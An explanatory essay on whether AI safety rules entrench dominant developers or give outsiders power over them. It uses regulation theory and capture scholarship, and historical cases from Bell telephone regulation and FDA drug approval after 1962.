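# Which AI safety rules protect dominant developers and which give outsiders power over them

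## What it means for a rule to entrench a company or shift power

AI safety rules are laws and official standards that aim to prevent harm by governing how companies build and release artificial intelligence systems. Some require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities or to report accidents. Others would let an authority halt a release. Most concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Any such rule also changes what those companies, their competitors and everyone else can do. A test that costs millions of dollars may inconvenience a company with billions in revenue but ruin a start-up. A right to inspect a company gives a public authority new power over it.

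A rule entrenches an incumbent, a company that already dominates its market, when it makes the company's position harder for rivals, the public or the state to challenge. A rule shifts power away from the incumbent when it gives someone the company does not control the power to inspect, stop, correct or penalise it. AI law is young, so much of the evidence about which rules have which effect comes from older industries such as telephones, drugs and banking. The ideas for sorting that evidence come mainly from the socialist strategy debates of the 1960s and the economics of regulation developed in Chicago a few years later.

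### Reforms that leave power where it is

In *Strategy for Labor* (1964, English translation 1967), the Austrian-French theorist André Gorz distinguished reformist from non-reformist reforms. A reformist reform subordinates its aims to "the criteria of rationality and practicability of a given system", while a non-reformist reform starts from "what should be made possible in terms of human needs and demands" (quoted in Green 2018, *Data Science as Political Action*). Green applies the distinction to American bail. Many defendants stay in jail before trial because they cannot pay for release, and reformers proposed replacing the payment with an algorithm that predicts who will be rearrested or miss a court date. Green calls this reformist because it keeps pretrial detention and improves the method of choosing whom to detain. Ending cash bail and pretrial detention would also be a partial change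 that answers the same complaint, but it would be non-reformist.

Knowing where a reform starts from doesn't help much in predicting how a statute will work, but Gorz also had a test based on power. *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (Engler and Engler, 2021) reconstructs this test, under which a structural reform assumes "a modification of the relations of power", with workers taking over powers strong enough to keep and extend what they have won. Gorz's model case was workers' control over production. How workers win a reform also matters. A raise won in a bitter strike differs from an equal raise handed down by an employer, and even workers' control can lose its meaning if a government merely decrees it and bureaucrats run it. Opponents will whittle down any gain unless its supporters use it to push further.

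Gorz argued that a programme to build 500,000 homes could be "neo-capitalist or anti-capitalist", depending on whether it expropriated the landowners and whether construction became a public service. Likewise, a rule can't be classified from a phrase like "mandatory testing", which doesn't specify who runs the test or what happens after a failure.

The law professor Amna Akbar brought the idea into American legal scholarship. Akbar (2023), in *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy*, describes reforms that redistribute power and "reconstitute who governs and how". These reforms look beyond what law alone can achieve, accept conflict where liberal reform prefers neutrality, aim to shift the balance of power, and build mass organisations that prepare people to govern. Akbar admits that the line between reformist and non-reformist demands is blurry. In a companion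 essay, *A Horizon Beyond Legalism*, she imagines a coalition that demands a five per cent cut to a police budget, which one member wants as a step towards abolishing the police and another wants in order to restore the police's legitimacy. She considers the demand non-reformist only so far as it belongs to a larger struggle, and she would let movements rather than academics judge whether it does.

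That answer is reasonable for a movement choosing its campaigns, but it is less useful to someone reading a bill, since the same text could fall on either side. Activists have proposed tests that are easier to apply elsewhere. Critical Resistance, a group that campaigns to abolish prisons, asks whether a reform will expand the system the group wants to dismantle, and whether campaigners will have to undo the reform later. The lawyer and organiser Marbre Stahly-Butts asks whether a reform shifts any power or resources. With the socialist goal left out, these questions work well enough for companies. We can ask whether an AI rule makes a dominant developer more necessary to the state, whether lawmakers would have to repeal it before they could pass a stronger one, and whether it gives anyone outside the company a new power, or a budget to use that power.

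Critics of technology policy already reason this way. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) concedes that transparency can help people understand an algorithm that affects them, but argues that an effective remedy still depends on the company's goodwill and on state oversight. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) similarly objects that a company that complies with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, can claim that its surveillance is transparent and acceptable, which draws attention away from whether the product should exist. Neither text measures whether companies became harder to regulate after they complied. Disclosure can also give outsiders more power over a company, since courts and regulators can rarely punish conduct they don't know about. Gorz's housing example suggests that the value of transparency depends on the powers that come with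 it.

### Industries that seek their own regulation

Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treats regulation as a product that governments supply and interest groups demand. Stigler wrote that regulation, "as a rule", is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The opening passage, which Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018) reprints, also allows that a government may thrust regulation upon an industry.

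Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, lay out the argument that businesses seek to use the state's unique power to compel people to pay and obey. They want four things from it: subsidies, control over who may enter the market, rules that hamper substitutes for their product or help complementary goods, and fixed prices. A subsidy is usually not their first choice, because newcomers will claim a share of it, while a barrier to entry keeps newcomers out. Grandfather clauses, which exempt existing companies from a new requirement, have much the same effect because they raise the relative cost of entering late. Industries tend to win these contests because each voter has little reason to study a rule, while a company with a large stake will organise, donate and offer jobs.

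Stigler's evidence did not fully support his thesis. In the 1930s, American states with shorter rail freight hauls set stricter limits on truck weight, and Stigler inferred that railroads were restricting a competitor on the routes where trucks threatened them most. Carrigan and Coglianese cite another explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, that thinly populated states have longer rail hauls and heavy trucks also endanger fewer people there. Stigler's second test, on the licensing of occupations such as dentistry and embalming, gave results that he himself called "not robust". Within a few years of his study, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which is hard to explain if incumbents control their regulators.

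Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, corrected the theory in 1976. Regulators in Peltzman's model try to maximise political support, which comes from voters as well as producers, as Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* explains. The case of a regulated price shows the logic. Let M stand for political support, p for the price and π for the industry's profit, which depends on the price: π = f(p). Support falls when the price rises, because buyers vote, and rises with profit, because producers reward their friends. The regulator gains most support where

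M_p + M_π · f_p = 0

Each subscript marks a rate of change, so M_p is how support changes as the price rises. M_p is negative and M_π is positive, so f_p must be positive, which means that profit would still grow if the price rose above the regulator's preferred level. A monopolist would keep raising the price until f_p reached zero. So the industry gets something, but less than it would choose for itself, and the gap depends on how strongly buyers can punish the regulator.

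Peltzman later added that rules with net benefits can still weaken competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving a drug safe and effective costs so much that large companies can do it far more easily than small innovators, and the American bank reforms of 2010 drove out many smaller banks.

### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture is the usual name for what Stigler described, though Stigler's article never used the phrase. It is also an easy accusation to make. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, by the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture therefore owes three things:

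- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
- a demonstrated shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

A rule does not meet this standard just because it benefits an industry, since the benefit may be a coincidence, a mistake or a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who argued that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". They also re-examine a letter of 1892 that is often cited as evidence of capture. In it, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter proves that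 Olney expected capture, but not that it happened.

Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests using statutes as a working measure of the public interest, since elected bodies passed them and courts upheld them. That works adequately for judging agencies that drift from their mandate, but badly where the industry influenced the statute itself. An analysis of AI laws must therefore also cover how they were drafted and how companies lobbied over them.

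The standard is strict, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases. It tests for capture, which concerns how a rule came about, whereas entrenchment concerns what the rule does. A legislature with good intentions can write a rule that drives out small competitors, and a company can lobby for a rule that later constrains it.

An industry can gain control over its regulator when the regulator depends on it for facts or receives more facts from it than it can process. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner named this information capture, and it requires no bribes or revolving door. New technology makes it worse, because existing agencies lack the expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively and so turn to industry experts for guidance, according to work cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026). *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) adds that society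 learns most of a technology's harms by using it, that companies know about them sooner than the government does, and that the industry grows strong enough politically to resist officials while they are still learning. The first companies in the market are also the first in politics, where they can lobby for standards that match their own technical approach. Callander describes this mechanism but doesn't measure it, and offers the cryptocurrency industry's huge spending on the 2024 American elections as a warning.

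### Where the two traditions part

Both traditions expect companies to bend rules to their purposes, but they disagree about the remedy. Writers who follow Gorz want power to pass to people outside the company, and they distrust a rule that leaves the company in charge. Those who follow Stigler have often distrusted the rule itself. Carpenter and Moss complain that the literature moves from "regulators serve industry" to "abolish the regulation" with little in between, so they distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule, or with a complete replacement of the rule and its agency. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the rule's benefits, but the public is still better off than it would be without the rule. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common, in which case the usual remedy would be to repair the rule.

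Dickinson applies the deregulatory argument to AI. New technologies, Dickinson argues, set off a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation, and the resulting laws entrench incumbents and fix answers before the questions are settled. Dickinson would rely mainly on the long-standing general law of fraud, injury and contract. Callander also treats the questions as unsettled, but wants the legislature to act early by giving a designated agency authority over AI before the industry can block it. The two positions are partly compatible, because a legislature can create an authority early and leave the detailed technical requirements until later. The lawsuits for damages that Dickinson favours are also an external check, since they give injured people power over the company. Their weakness is that injured people have to find out what went wrong inside the company.

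### One rule, two effects

Assessing a rule's effect on competitors separately from its effect on outsiders' power eases much of the disagreement. A rule can make it more expensive to compete with a dominant company, and it can give outsiders more power over that company. Drug approval does both. Requiring an expensive report that nobody has authority to act on does only the first, while a power to inspect only the largest companies does mostly the second.

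Suppose a safety requirement costs every developer $5 million a year, whatever its size, and is then changed to exempt companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the small company pays 500 times as large a share of its revenue as the large one, and few investors would fund a start-up that lost a quarter of its revenue to the rule each year. The exemption removes that barrier but creates a smaller one at the revenue threshold, where a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in revenue and a $5 million bill. A fee of 0.05% of revenue would avoid the jump, with the largest company still paying $5 million and the smallest paying $10,000. An exemption also leaves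 the small company unchecked, and a small company can build something dangerous.

The table doesn't show whether the public has gained any power over the $10 billion company. Rivals would face the same cost whether the $5 million paid for a report by a consultant whom the company hired and can fire, or for a government inspector who can demand documents and stop a release.

Five questions bring out both effects in a particular rule.

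1. Who can now act who could not before? The answer should name a party outside the company, such as a regulator, a court, an employee or an injured customer, and something that party can do, such as demanding records, ordering a halt or suing. This is Stahly-Butts's question about power in a form that a statute can answer.

2. Who pays, and how does the cost vary with size? Fixed costs favour large companies, and exemptions and proportional fees soften the effect. Grandfather clauses deserve a separate look, because they can spare the incumbent altogether.

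3. Who holds the information? If only the developer knows what its models can do, an official with sweeping legal powers may still have to take the developer's word. A regulator that runs its own tests or employs its own experts depends on the company less.

4. Who chooses and pays the checker? An auditor who needs the developer's business next year has a reason to be gentle this year, whatever the auditor's skill.

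5. Can the rule be quietly switched off, and does it remove other checks? An agency can stop enforcing a rule, or lose the budget to do so, while the text stays in force. A new rule can also displace stricter laws or close off lawsuits that people could bring before, so that the public ends up with less power over the company than it had at the start.

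## Telephone regulation and the Bell monopoly

For most of the twentieth century, American telephone regulation gave public officials power over the prices of AT&T, the parent of a group of local telephone companies known as the Bell System, but it also kept competitors away from AT&T's customers. AT&T had opposed regulation for years, but around 1907 it decided that it preferred regulation to competition.

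### Why Bell wanted regulators

After Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies entered the market. They began in small towns and farming areas that Bell had neglected, then moved into the cities Bell served. Bell operated 89 per cent of the country's 266,000 telephones at the start of 1894 and 50 per cent of its 6.1 million at the start of 1908, according to Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition*. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) cites a census figure of 51.2 per cent for 1907. Competition also cut AT&T's return on investment from an average of 46 per cent in the late 1800s to 8 per cent in 1906, according to *Unnatural Monopoly* (Thierer, 1994).

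Bell and most of its rivals refused to connect their networks, so a business that wanted to reach everyone in town had to rent two telephones. In 1907 the Morgan banking interests took over AT&T and installed Theodore Vail as president, and Vail used this problem to argue for monopoly. *Universal Service* (Mueller 1997) reconstructs his argument from AT&T's annual reports. Vail reasoned that a telephone becomes more useful as more people join the network, so dividing users between two networks wastes much of its value, and one company should control the whole system. That company might overcharge, but a commission of experts could supervise its prices. He argued that competition and regulation were "inconsistent with each other" and that the public had to choose. The plan's slogan, "universal service", meant that every telephone user could call every other, not yet that every home would have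 a telephone.

States could instead have ended the nuisance by ordering the rival networks to connect. Wisconsin did this in La Crosse, where Bell had 1,400 subscribers and an independent had 4,200. Customers no longer needed a Bell telephone to reach Bell's long-distance lines. Although the commission made them pay a surcharge, they left Bell's local exchange over the next four years until it closed and the independent's network was the only one in the city. Many independents disliked compulsory connection too, because they expected companies that had to cooperate on every call to stop competing.

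### How the monopoly gained legal protection

By 1913 AT&T faced a federal antitrust case and a Postmaster General who wanted the government to own the long-distance lines. It settled that December with a letter from a vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, which became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell its shares in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies and open its long-distance lines to independents. Bell then had about 55 per cent of the market, according to Janson and Yoo.

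Bell's offer to share its long-distance lines did little for independents. As Mueller explains, it covered only calls between exchanges more than fifty miles apart, but about 95 per cent of calls covered shorter distances. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents extra per call, and Bell's customers still could not call the independent's customers. Mueller found no evidence that any sizable independent accepted these terms.

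Historians disagree about how much AT&T's promise to stop buying rivals achieved. Bell bought 135,924 telephone stations in 1912 and 19,187 in 1913, according to History of Computer Communications. Its purchases stayed low until 1917, when it bought 131,853. Janson and Yoo conclude that the commitment worked for at least three years. But AT&T had already paused its purchases in 1912 at the Attorney General's request, so the commitment extended an existing pause. The drop in purchases also overstates how much the commitment helped customers, because the government let Bell and the independents trade territories, which left each with a local monopoly. By Mueller's count, the number of larger towns and cities with competing exchanges fell from 293 at the start of 1914 to 147 at the start of 1918.

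The federal government then took over the telephone system as a war measure for a year from August 1918. Postmaster General Albert Burleson encouraged competing companies to merge and approved about $50 million in rate increases, of which Thierer estimates that AT&T received $42 million. The increases were unpopular and helped end federal control, but Congress kept the policy of consolidation. The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 let competing telephone companies merge with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that then oversaw telephones. The independents lobbied for the Act too, since many wanted to sell. The commission approved 271 of the 274 acquisitions it considered between 1921 and 1934, according to History of Computer Communications.

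King estimated in *Telephones* (1922) that AT&T controlled about four-fifths of the country's telephone business. Janson and Yoo also give Bell 80 per cent of the market by 1934, though King's estimate may not be comparable with a share of telephones.

State commissions controlled prices and, in many places, whether new companies could enter the market. By 1922, 40 of the 48 states regulated telephone rates. Ohio required a company to obtain a certificate of public convenience and necessity before it entered another company's territory. In 1912 the state's commission refused a certificate to a company that offered lower rates in the village of New Washington, even though the village government supported the application. In another case, the commission rejected a company that wanted to replace a neighbour with badly maintained equipment, reasoning that customers could complain to the commission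 instead. The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and extended the certificate requirement to interstate service.

### What Bell gained from the bargain

Under this system, a commission allowed a telephone company to collect enough revenue to cover its expenses and earn a set return on its capital. In symbols,

R = E + r × B

where R is the revenue the company may collect, E its operating expenses, B the value of the capital it has invested and r the permitted rate of return. A company with expenses of $60 million, a network worth $100 million and a permitted return of 8 per cent could collect $68 million. It could not charge monopoly prices, at least on paper, but no competitor could undercut it either. The economic historian Gerald Brock, whom Thierer quotes, describes the trade as "a limited but guaranteed return on capital" in place of the market's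 uncertainty. Brock adds that it gave Bell a weapon for excluding competitors and made nationalisation less likely. Bell had obtained the barrier to entry that Stigler thought industries usually prefer to a subsidy.

The formula also gave Bell a reason to own as much equipment as possible. If it spent another $10 million on its network, it could earn another $800,000 a year. Telephones that customers rented from Bell counted towards B, but those they bought from other makers did not.

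Regulators gained power over prices but were poorly placed to use it. Brock argues that divided state and federal authority and Bell's complicated corporate structure prevented effective control. The regulators' information often came from Bell. Mueller found that when the Buffalo Chamber of Commerce assessed a merger in 1916, it relied almost entirely on figures from Bell's New York company to predict how rates would change. To keep regulators content, Bell's managers in the 1970s moved long-distance revenue to the local companies so that basic home service would never cost more per month than a pizza, a rule the National Endowment for the Humanities calls the "pizza test". Peltzman's model predicts this kind of compromise between the industry and voters.

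### Did regulation create the monopoly?

Thierer, writing from a free-market position, argues that competition was working until officials suppressed it. Thierer also argues that telephones didn't fit the usual justification for monopoly, that one large company can serve everyone most cheaply. Janson and Yoo support the second claim with 1916 data showing that the cost per telephone rose with the number of telephones a company served. Operators connected calls by hand, so a growing city needed more switchboards and more lines between them.

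Mueller gives more weight to the customers. Business users and city governments were tired of paying for two telephones, and in 1917 an amendment permitting telephone mergers passed in Kentucky with 63 per cent of the vote. In Buffalo, the head of the independent company reported that subscribers were drifting to the larger network despite his lower rates and new automatic equipment. Richard John's history *Network Nation* places more of the blame on the independents' managers. *The Love of Monopoly*, Wu's review of the book, summarises its account of Chicago, the one major city that the independents seriously contested. Their company there was badly run and eventually offered Bell an agreement not to compete. On this account, Bell had largely won before Congress ratified its victory in 1921. But in Infostory's *The Richard John Interview* (2011), John names the influence of political structure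 on business strategy as a central theme of the book.

Regulation probably ratified local telephone monopolies that were already forming and helped to create Bell's national one. By Mueller's count, the number of cities with competing exchanges peaked at 483 in 1904, three years before Vail returned to AT&T, and had fallen to 310 by 1913. Local competition was therefore shrinking before the federal government approved of monopoly. But Bell still had only about 55 per cent of telephones in 1913, so the country was heading towards many local monopolies with different owners. Bell's share rose to 80 per cent later, while federal officials were encouraging or approving mergers and state commissions were turning newcomers away.

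### Harm to the network

Bell defended its control over equipment as a matter of safety. As early as 1907, an internal memo argued that telephones from other makers would not work as well on its system. Bell undermined that claim in October, when it began connecting independent exchanges that kept their own telephones, provided the equipment was of good quality. Yet for decades its tariffs, the published terms on which it offered service, banned customers from attaching any device the telephone company had not supplied, citing harm to the network. A faulty device could indeed put a dangerous voltage on a line or disturb other people's calls, but Bell both judged the danger and sold the only permitted equipment.

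The first successful challenge came from the maker of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear a call. It had no electrical connection to the line. The FCC upheld Bell's ban on the device, but a federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1956. The court held that subscribers may use their telephones in ways that benefit them without harming the public, and noted that anyone could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece.

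In 1968 the FCC applied that principle to the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to the telephone system, and struck down the general ban. AT&T then required customers to connect outside equipment through a protective device rented from the telephone company, so it still controlled the safety check and earned money from it. The FCC ended that control in the mid-1970s by publishing technical standards and registering any equipment that met them. This still protected the network from dangerous devices, but manufacturers could now prove their products were safe without AT&T's consent. According to ProMarket, competition increased and equipment prices fell after Carterfone and the later break-up of AT&T.

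### The break-up

Long-distance service opened in a similar way. American Heritage explains that a rival once needed to copy Bell's wires across the country, but microwave radio made that unnecessary. The main remaining barrier was permission from the regulator. In 1969 the FCC allowed a small company called MCI to build a microwave link between Chicago and St. Louis. In 1973 AT&T's chief executive, John deButts, was still asking for a moratorium on "further experiments in economics", by which he meant competition.

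The Justice Department sued AT&T the next year, accusing it of using its control of local lines to shut out rivals in long distance and equipment. In 1982 the two sides reached a settlement to break up the company, which by the end of 1983 had assets of $150 billion, more than General Motors, Ford, General Electric, IBM, Xerox and Coca-Cola combined, according to American Heritage. The split took effect on January 1, 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance and manufacturing businesses, and its local companies became seven independent regional companies. The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier connections as good as AT&T's. Competitors gained market share and prices fell.

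The pressure on AT&T came largely from outside its usual regulators. Hush-A-Phone, a small manufacturer, took the FCC to court and won, and the ruling led the FCC, which had been sympathetic to AT&T, to change its policy. The Justice Department brought the antitrust case under a law that the FCC did not administer.

### Sharing the local network

The break-up left the seven regional companies in control of local lines. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 tried to open those lines to competition. It required all carriers to connect with one another, and it required local incumbents to lease parts of their networks to competitors, so that a newcomer could serve a household without laying a second wire to it. As an incentive, the Act let the regional companies enter the long-distance market in their own territories once they had opened their local networks. ProMarket cites evidence that connection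 between networks increased market entry and benefited consumers.

The leasing rules were harder to sustain than the connection rules, because the FCC had to decide which parts of a network the owner must share, and regulators had to set the price. The incumbents challenged those decisions in court for years. By 2005 the FCC had withdrawn the rule that let a newcomer lease a complete local telephone service at a regulated price. By then the regional companies had also won permission to enter long distance, so that reward no longer gave them a reason to comply.

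The industry consolidated at about the same time. SBC, one of the seven regional companies, bought its former parent AT&T in 2005 and took the AT&T name. Verizon, which had absorbed two others, finished buying MCI in early 2006. By the end of that year the seven companies had become three. Wu dates the country's second period of vigorous telephone competition from about 1984 to 2006.

Some rules from the period outlasted leasing. Customers can still attach any approved telephone and keep their number when they change companies. Those rules require little more of the incumbent than following a published standard, and millions of customers would notice if they were removed. Leasing, by contrast, required regulators to defend a price every year against companies that lost money whenever a rival paid it. According to ProMarket, monopolies can outwait enforcers because political attention moves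 on and officials leave for private jobs.

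## Drug approval after 1962

For decades Bell decided for itself which devices were safe to attach to its network. American drug companies lost the equivalent power in 1962, when Congress barred them from selling a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accepted evidence that the drug was safe and effective. People who call for an "FDA for AI" have this system in mind. Economists also cite it as a safety rule that sheltered large companies from small ones. There is good evidence for both views.

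### How a bill about prices became a safety law

In 1937 an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, whose maker had dissolved the drug in a poison, killed more than 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to send the FDA safety data before they sold a new drug. But until 1962, a company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, as Junod explains in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*.

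Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, held hearings on the drug industry in the late 1950s because he thought drugs cost too much. The companies answered that research was expensive, which led senators to ask what the research consisted of. The FDA's chief lawyer later recalled that a company doctor would hand out samples to local physicians, and one would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and "they all got along fine".

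Kefauver's bill, which was meant to reduce drug companies' market power, made little progress until 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve the drug because the safety data were inadequate. But the company seeking approval had already sent it to 1,200 American doctors, and 17 affected babies were born in the United States, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Congress passed a rewritten bill unanimously that October. The new version had lost most of the provisions meant to increase price competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. The law also made the drug market more expensive to enter.

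Under the law, known as the Kefauver-Harris amendments, a company now had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, however long that took, and had to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA also gained the power to regulate prescription drug advertising, inspect factories regularly and withdraw drugs from sale. The law had no grandfather clause for drugs approved on safety alone since 1938, so the FDA had to re-examine them and established companies had to defend products they were already selling.

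### Control over what counts as evidence

The amendments required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which American lawyers consider a fairly low standard. A late compromise made them stronger by requiring that the evidence come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. The industry did not understand what it had accepted, but a government lawyer did, and remarked that the wording "gives us all kinds of power".

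That power became clear during the re-examination of the older drugs. Thirty panels of outside experts rated them, and the FDA moved to withdraw those that failed. Courts blocked its first attempts, and the agency faced the possibility of having to hold a formal hearing on every drug. So it wrote rules defining an adequate study. Uncontrolled studies, which have no comparison group of patients who did not take the drug, no longer counted. A company that wanted a hearing needed positive results from at least two clinical studies that met the standard, and few old studies met it. By the end of 1971 the FDA had dealt with dozens of requests for hearings without granting one, and the courts upheld its approach. The programme eventually removed more than 1,000 drugs and drug combinations from the market.

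Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who questioned Stigler's trucking evidence, distinguishes three kinds of FDA power in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010). The agency can give orders, for example about manufacturing, it can veto a drug, and it can shape medical research methods, as it did with the three-phase trial sequence that regulators around the world have copied. The veto affects drug development even when the FDA doesn't use it, because companies abandon promising compounds they expect it to reject. Carpenter argues that capture can't explain most of this history, since the industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of these powers.

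Companies still run and pay for the trials, so the FDA depends on them for data. But since 1963, companies have had to file their animal results and their plan for the first human study before testing a drug on people. The agency therefore knows about a trial before it begins, and its own staff judge the results.

### Fewer new drugs

In 1973, three years before he published his general model of regulation, Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of what the amendments cost. He measured how the number of new chemical entities, or drugs with a never-before-sold active compound, varied with demand for medicines between 1948 and 1962. He then used that relationship to forecast the number of new drugs after 1962 and attributed the shortfall to the amendments. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), he estimated that they reduced the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16.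 Peltzman also checked whether patients were better off without the missing drugs, but expert ratings suggested that fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. He concluded that the amendments cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

The main weakness of Peltzman's method is that it attributes to regulation everything that demand did not predict. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list other possible causes. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Better toxicology made careful companies run more tests regardless of the law. Thalidomide also frightened doctors and manufacturers, and one economist argued that, as a result, new drugs would have declined even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

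The evidence on ineffective drugs is also open to dispute. The FDA's re-examination found about 30 per cent of some 3,400 older products ineffective. This is compatible with Peltzman's figure because the FDA's products included combinations and copies, whereas Peltzman counted new compounds. His figure therefore leaves out many of the worthless products that the amendments removed. Peltzman also looked at whether new drugs lost sales as doctors gained experience with them, but experience can mislead. In the 1930s the maker of Banbar, a useless diabetes remedy containing milk sugar and horsetail, defended it in court with letters from grateful customers. The maker won, even though officials matched a selection of the letters with death certificates showing that their writers had died of diabetes.

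Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate the law from the other causes by using Britain as a comparison. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971, and thalidomide and the state of science affected both countries. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall captures everything except the tougher American rules, those rules account for a remaining factor of about two. Their main regression gives a similar answer:

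log(N/E) = a − 0.85D − (British trend)

Here N is the number of new drugs, E is earlier research spending, a is a constant and D is 0 before the amendments and 1 afterwards. The equation also includes a separate trend for the years before 1960. The cost per new drug is E/N, so the law multiplied it by e^0.85, or about 2.3. In other versions of the equation, the factor is as low as 1.8. Even by the higher estimate, other causes account for well over half of the total rise in costs.

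This estimate is more credible than Peltzman's, but the British productivity data include only two years before 1962. American rules also raised costs for British companies that sold in the United States, which would make the estimate too low. But the method counts any shock that hit only American companies in those years as an effect of regulation. A higher cost per drug also doesn't show whether the extra testing was worth the money.

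### Why small companies lost more

*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) used the same British comparison but separated American companies by how much they spent on research. Smaller companies suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest had moderate declines but apparently gained overall, because weaker competition increased their sales. This is close to a direct measurement of entrenchment. It doesn't show whether the drugs that small companies failed to develop would have been any good, or whether large companies had sought the advantage.

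Stigler would have inferred capture from the result. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, shows mathematically why that inference is unsafe. His model gives the regulator no friends in the industry. It watches patients in trials and tries to work out how dangerous a drug is:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

X(t) is the harm observed by time t, μ is the drug's true danger, z(t) is random noise and σ is the size of that noise. Dividing the observed harm by the time elapsed estimates μ with a typical error of σ/√t, so a review four times as long halves the error. Because approval is hard to reverse and a bad drug damages the agency's reputation, the agency keeps waiting after a drug's benefits first appear to outweigh its dangers. It stops when more information is no longer worth the delay.

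Larger and older companies gain from this in several ways:

- The agency knows a company that has submitted many drugs, so it starts with less uncertainty and decides sooner. In the model this holds even if the company's safety record is worse than average.
- Patients who have no treatment press hard for the first one. Once they have it, the pressure drops, and the next drug waits longer even if it is better.
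- A delay that a large company can absorb may finish off a start-up with a single product.

*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues, 2010) tested the second of these mechanisms on 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and later approved by the FDA. The later a drug arrived among those for its disease, the longer its review took. A one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of its order of arrival was associated with 3.6 more months of review. Differences between diseases explained much of this pattern and differences between companies did not, which favours patient pressure over capture as the explanation. The gap also appears to have widened after 1962. Because the sample contains only approved drugs, the study can't show whether later drugs were more likely to be abandoned or to fail. The correlation also can't rule out that the FDA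 reasonably spent less effort on drugs that patients needed less urgently.

According to *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, which analysed 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, familiarity and early entry were the two main reasons that larger companies got quicker decisions. If so, replacing the FDA's officials with more honest ones would not remove the advantage, but giving later drugs for the same disease a fixed place in the queue might reduce it.

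### Letting competitors reuse the proof

Until 1984, the requirement for trials could protect a drug from competition even after its patent expired. A company that wanted to copy a drug first approved after 1962 generally had to prove again that it was safe and effective, even if doctors had prescribed it for years. The Hatch-Waxman Act ended this duplication by letting the FDA rely on the evidence it had already accepted for the original. A generic maker now had to show only that its product contained the same active ingredient and delivered it to the body in the same way. In return, the original makers got longer patents, to make up for some of the time lost to testing and review, and a period in which generic makers could not rely on their data.

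The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that generics made up 19 per cent of the prescription drug market in 1984, measured in units such as tablets. Mulligan reports that they filled about 90 per cent of prescriptions by 2019. The Act contributed to that growth by making most of these generics far cheaper to bring to market, but insurers and state laws also encouraged pharmacists to use cheaper copies.

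Patients save more when a drug has more generic versions. The FDA found that a single generic sold for only 6 per cent less than the brand, while the discount reached 48 per cent with two approved generic makers and 56 per cent with three. About a quarter of markets had just one generic maker, partly because reviews were slow. The Act required the FDA to decide on generic applications within 180 days but set no penalty for missing the deadline, and by 2015 the median wait was 42 months. In 2017 a new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, published a list of drugs that had no patent protection and no generic, and Congress told the agency to give priority to markets with few competitors. Approvals rose from an average of 54 a month to 73. The chief executive of Teva, the largest generic company, blamed the extra competition for the company's falling profits.

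### Who pays the reviewers

Because the FDA was slow to review new drugs, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Companies pay the agency when they apply for approval, and in return the agency uses the money to hire reviewers and commits to deadlines. The law expires every five years, so the FDA regularly negotiates the next targets with the companies it regulates. Fees now pay for most of its work on human drugs.

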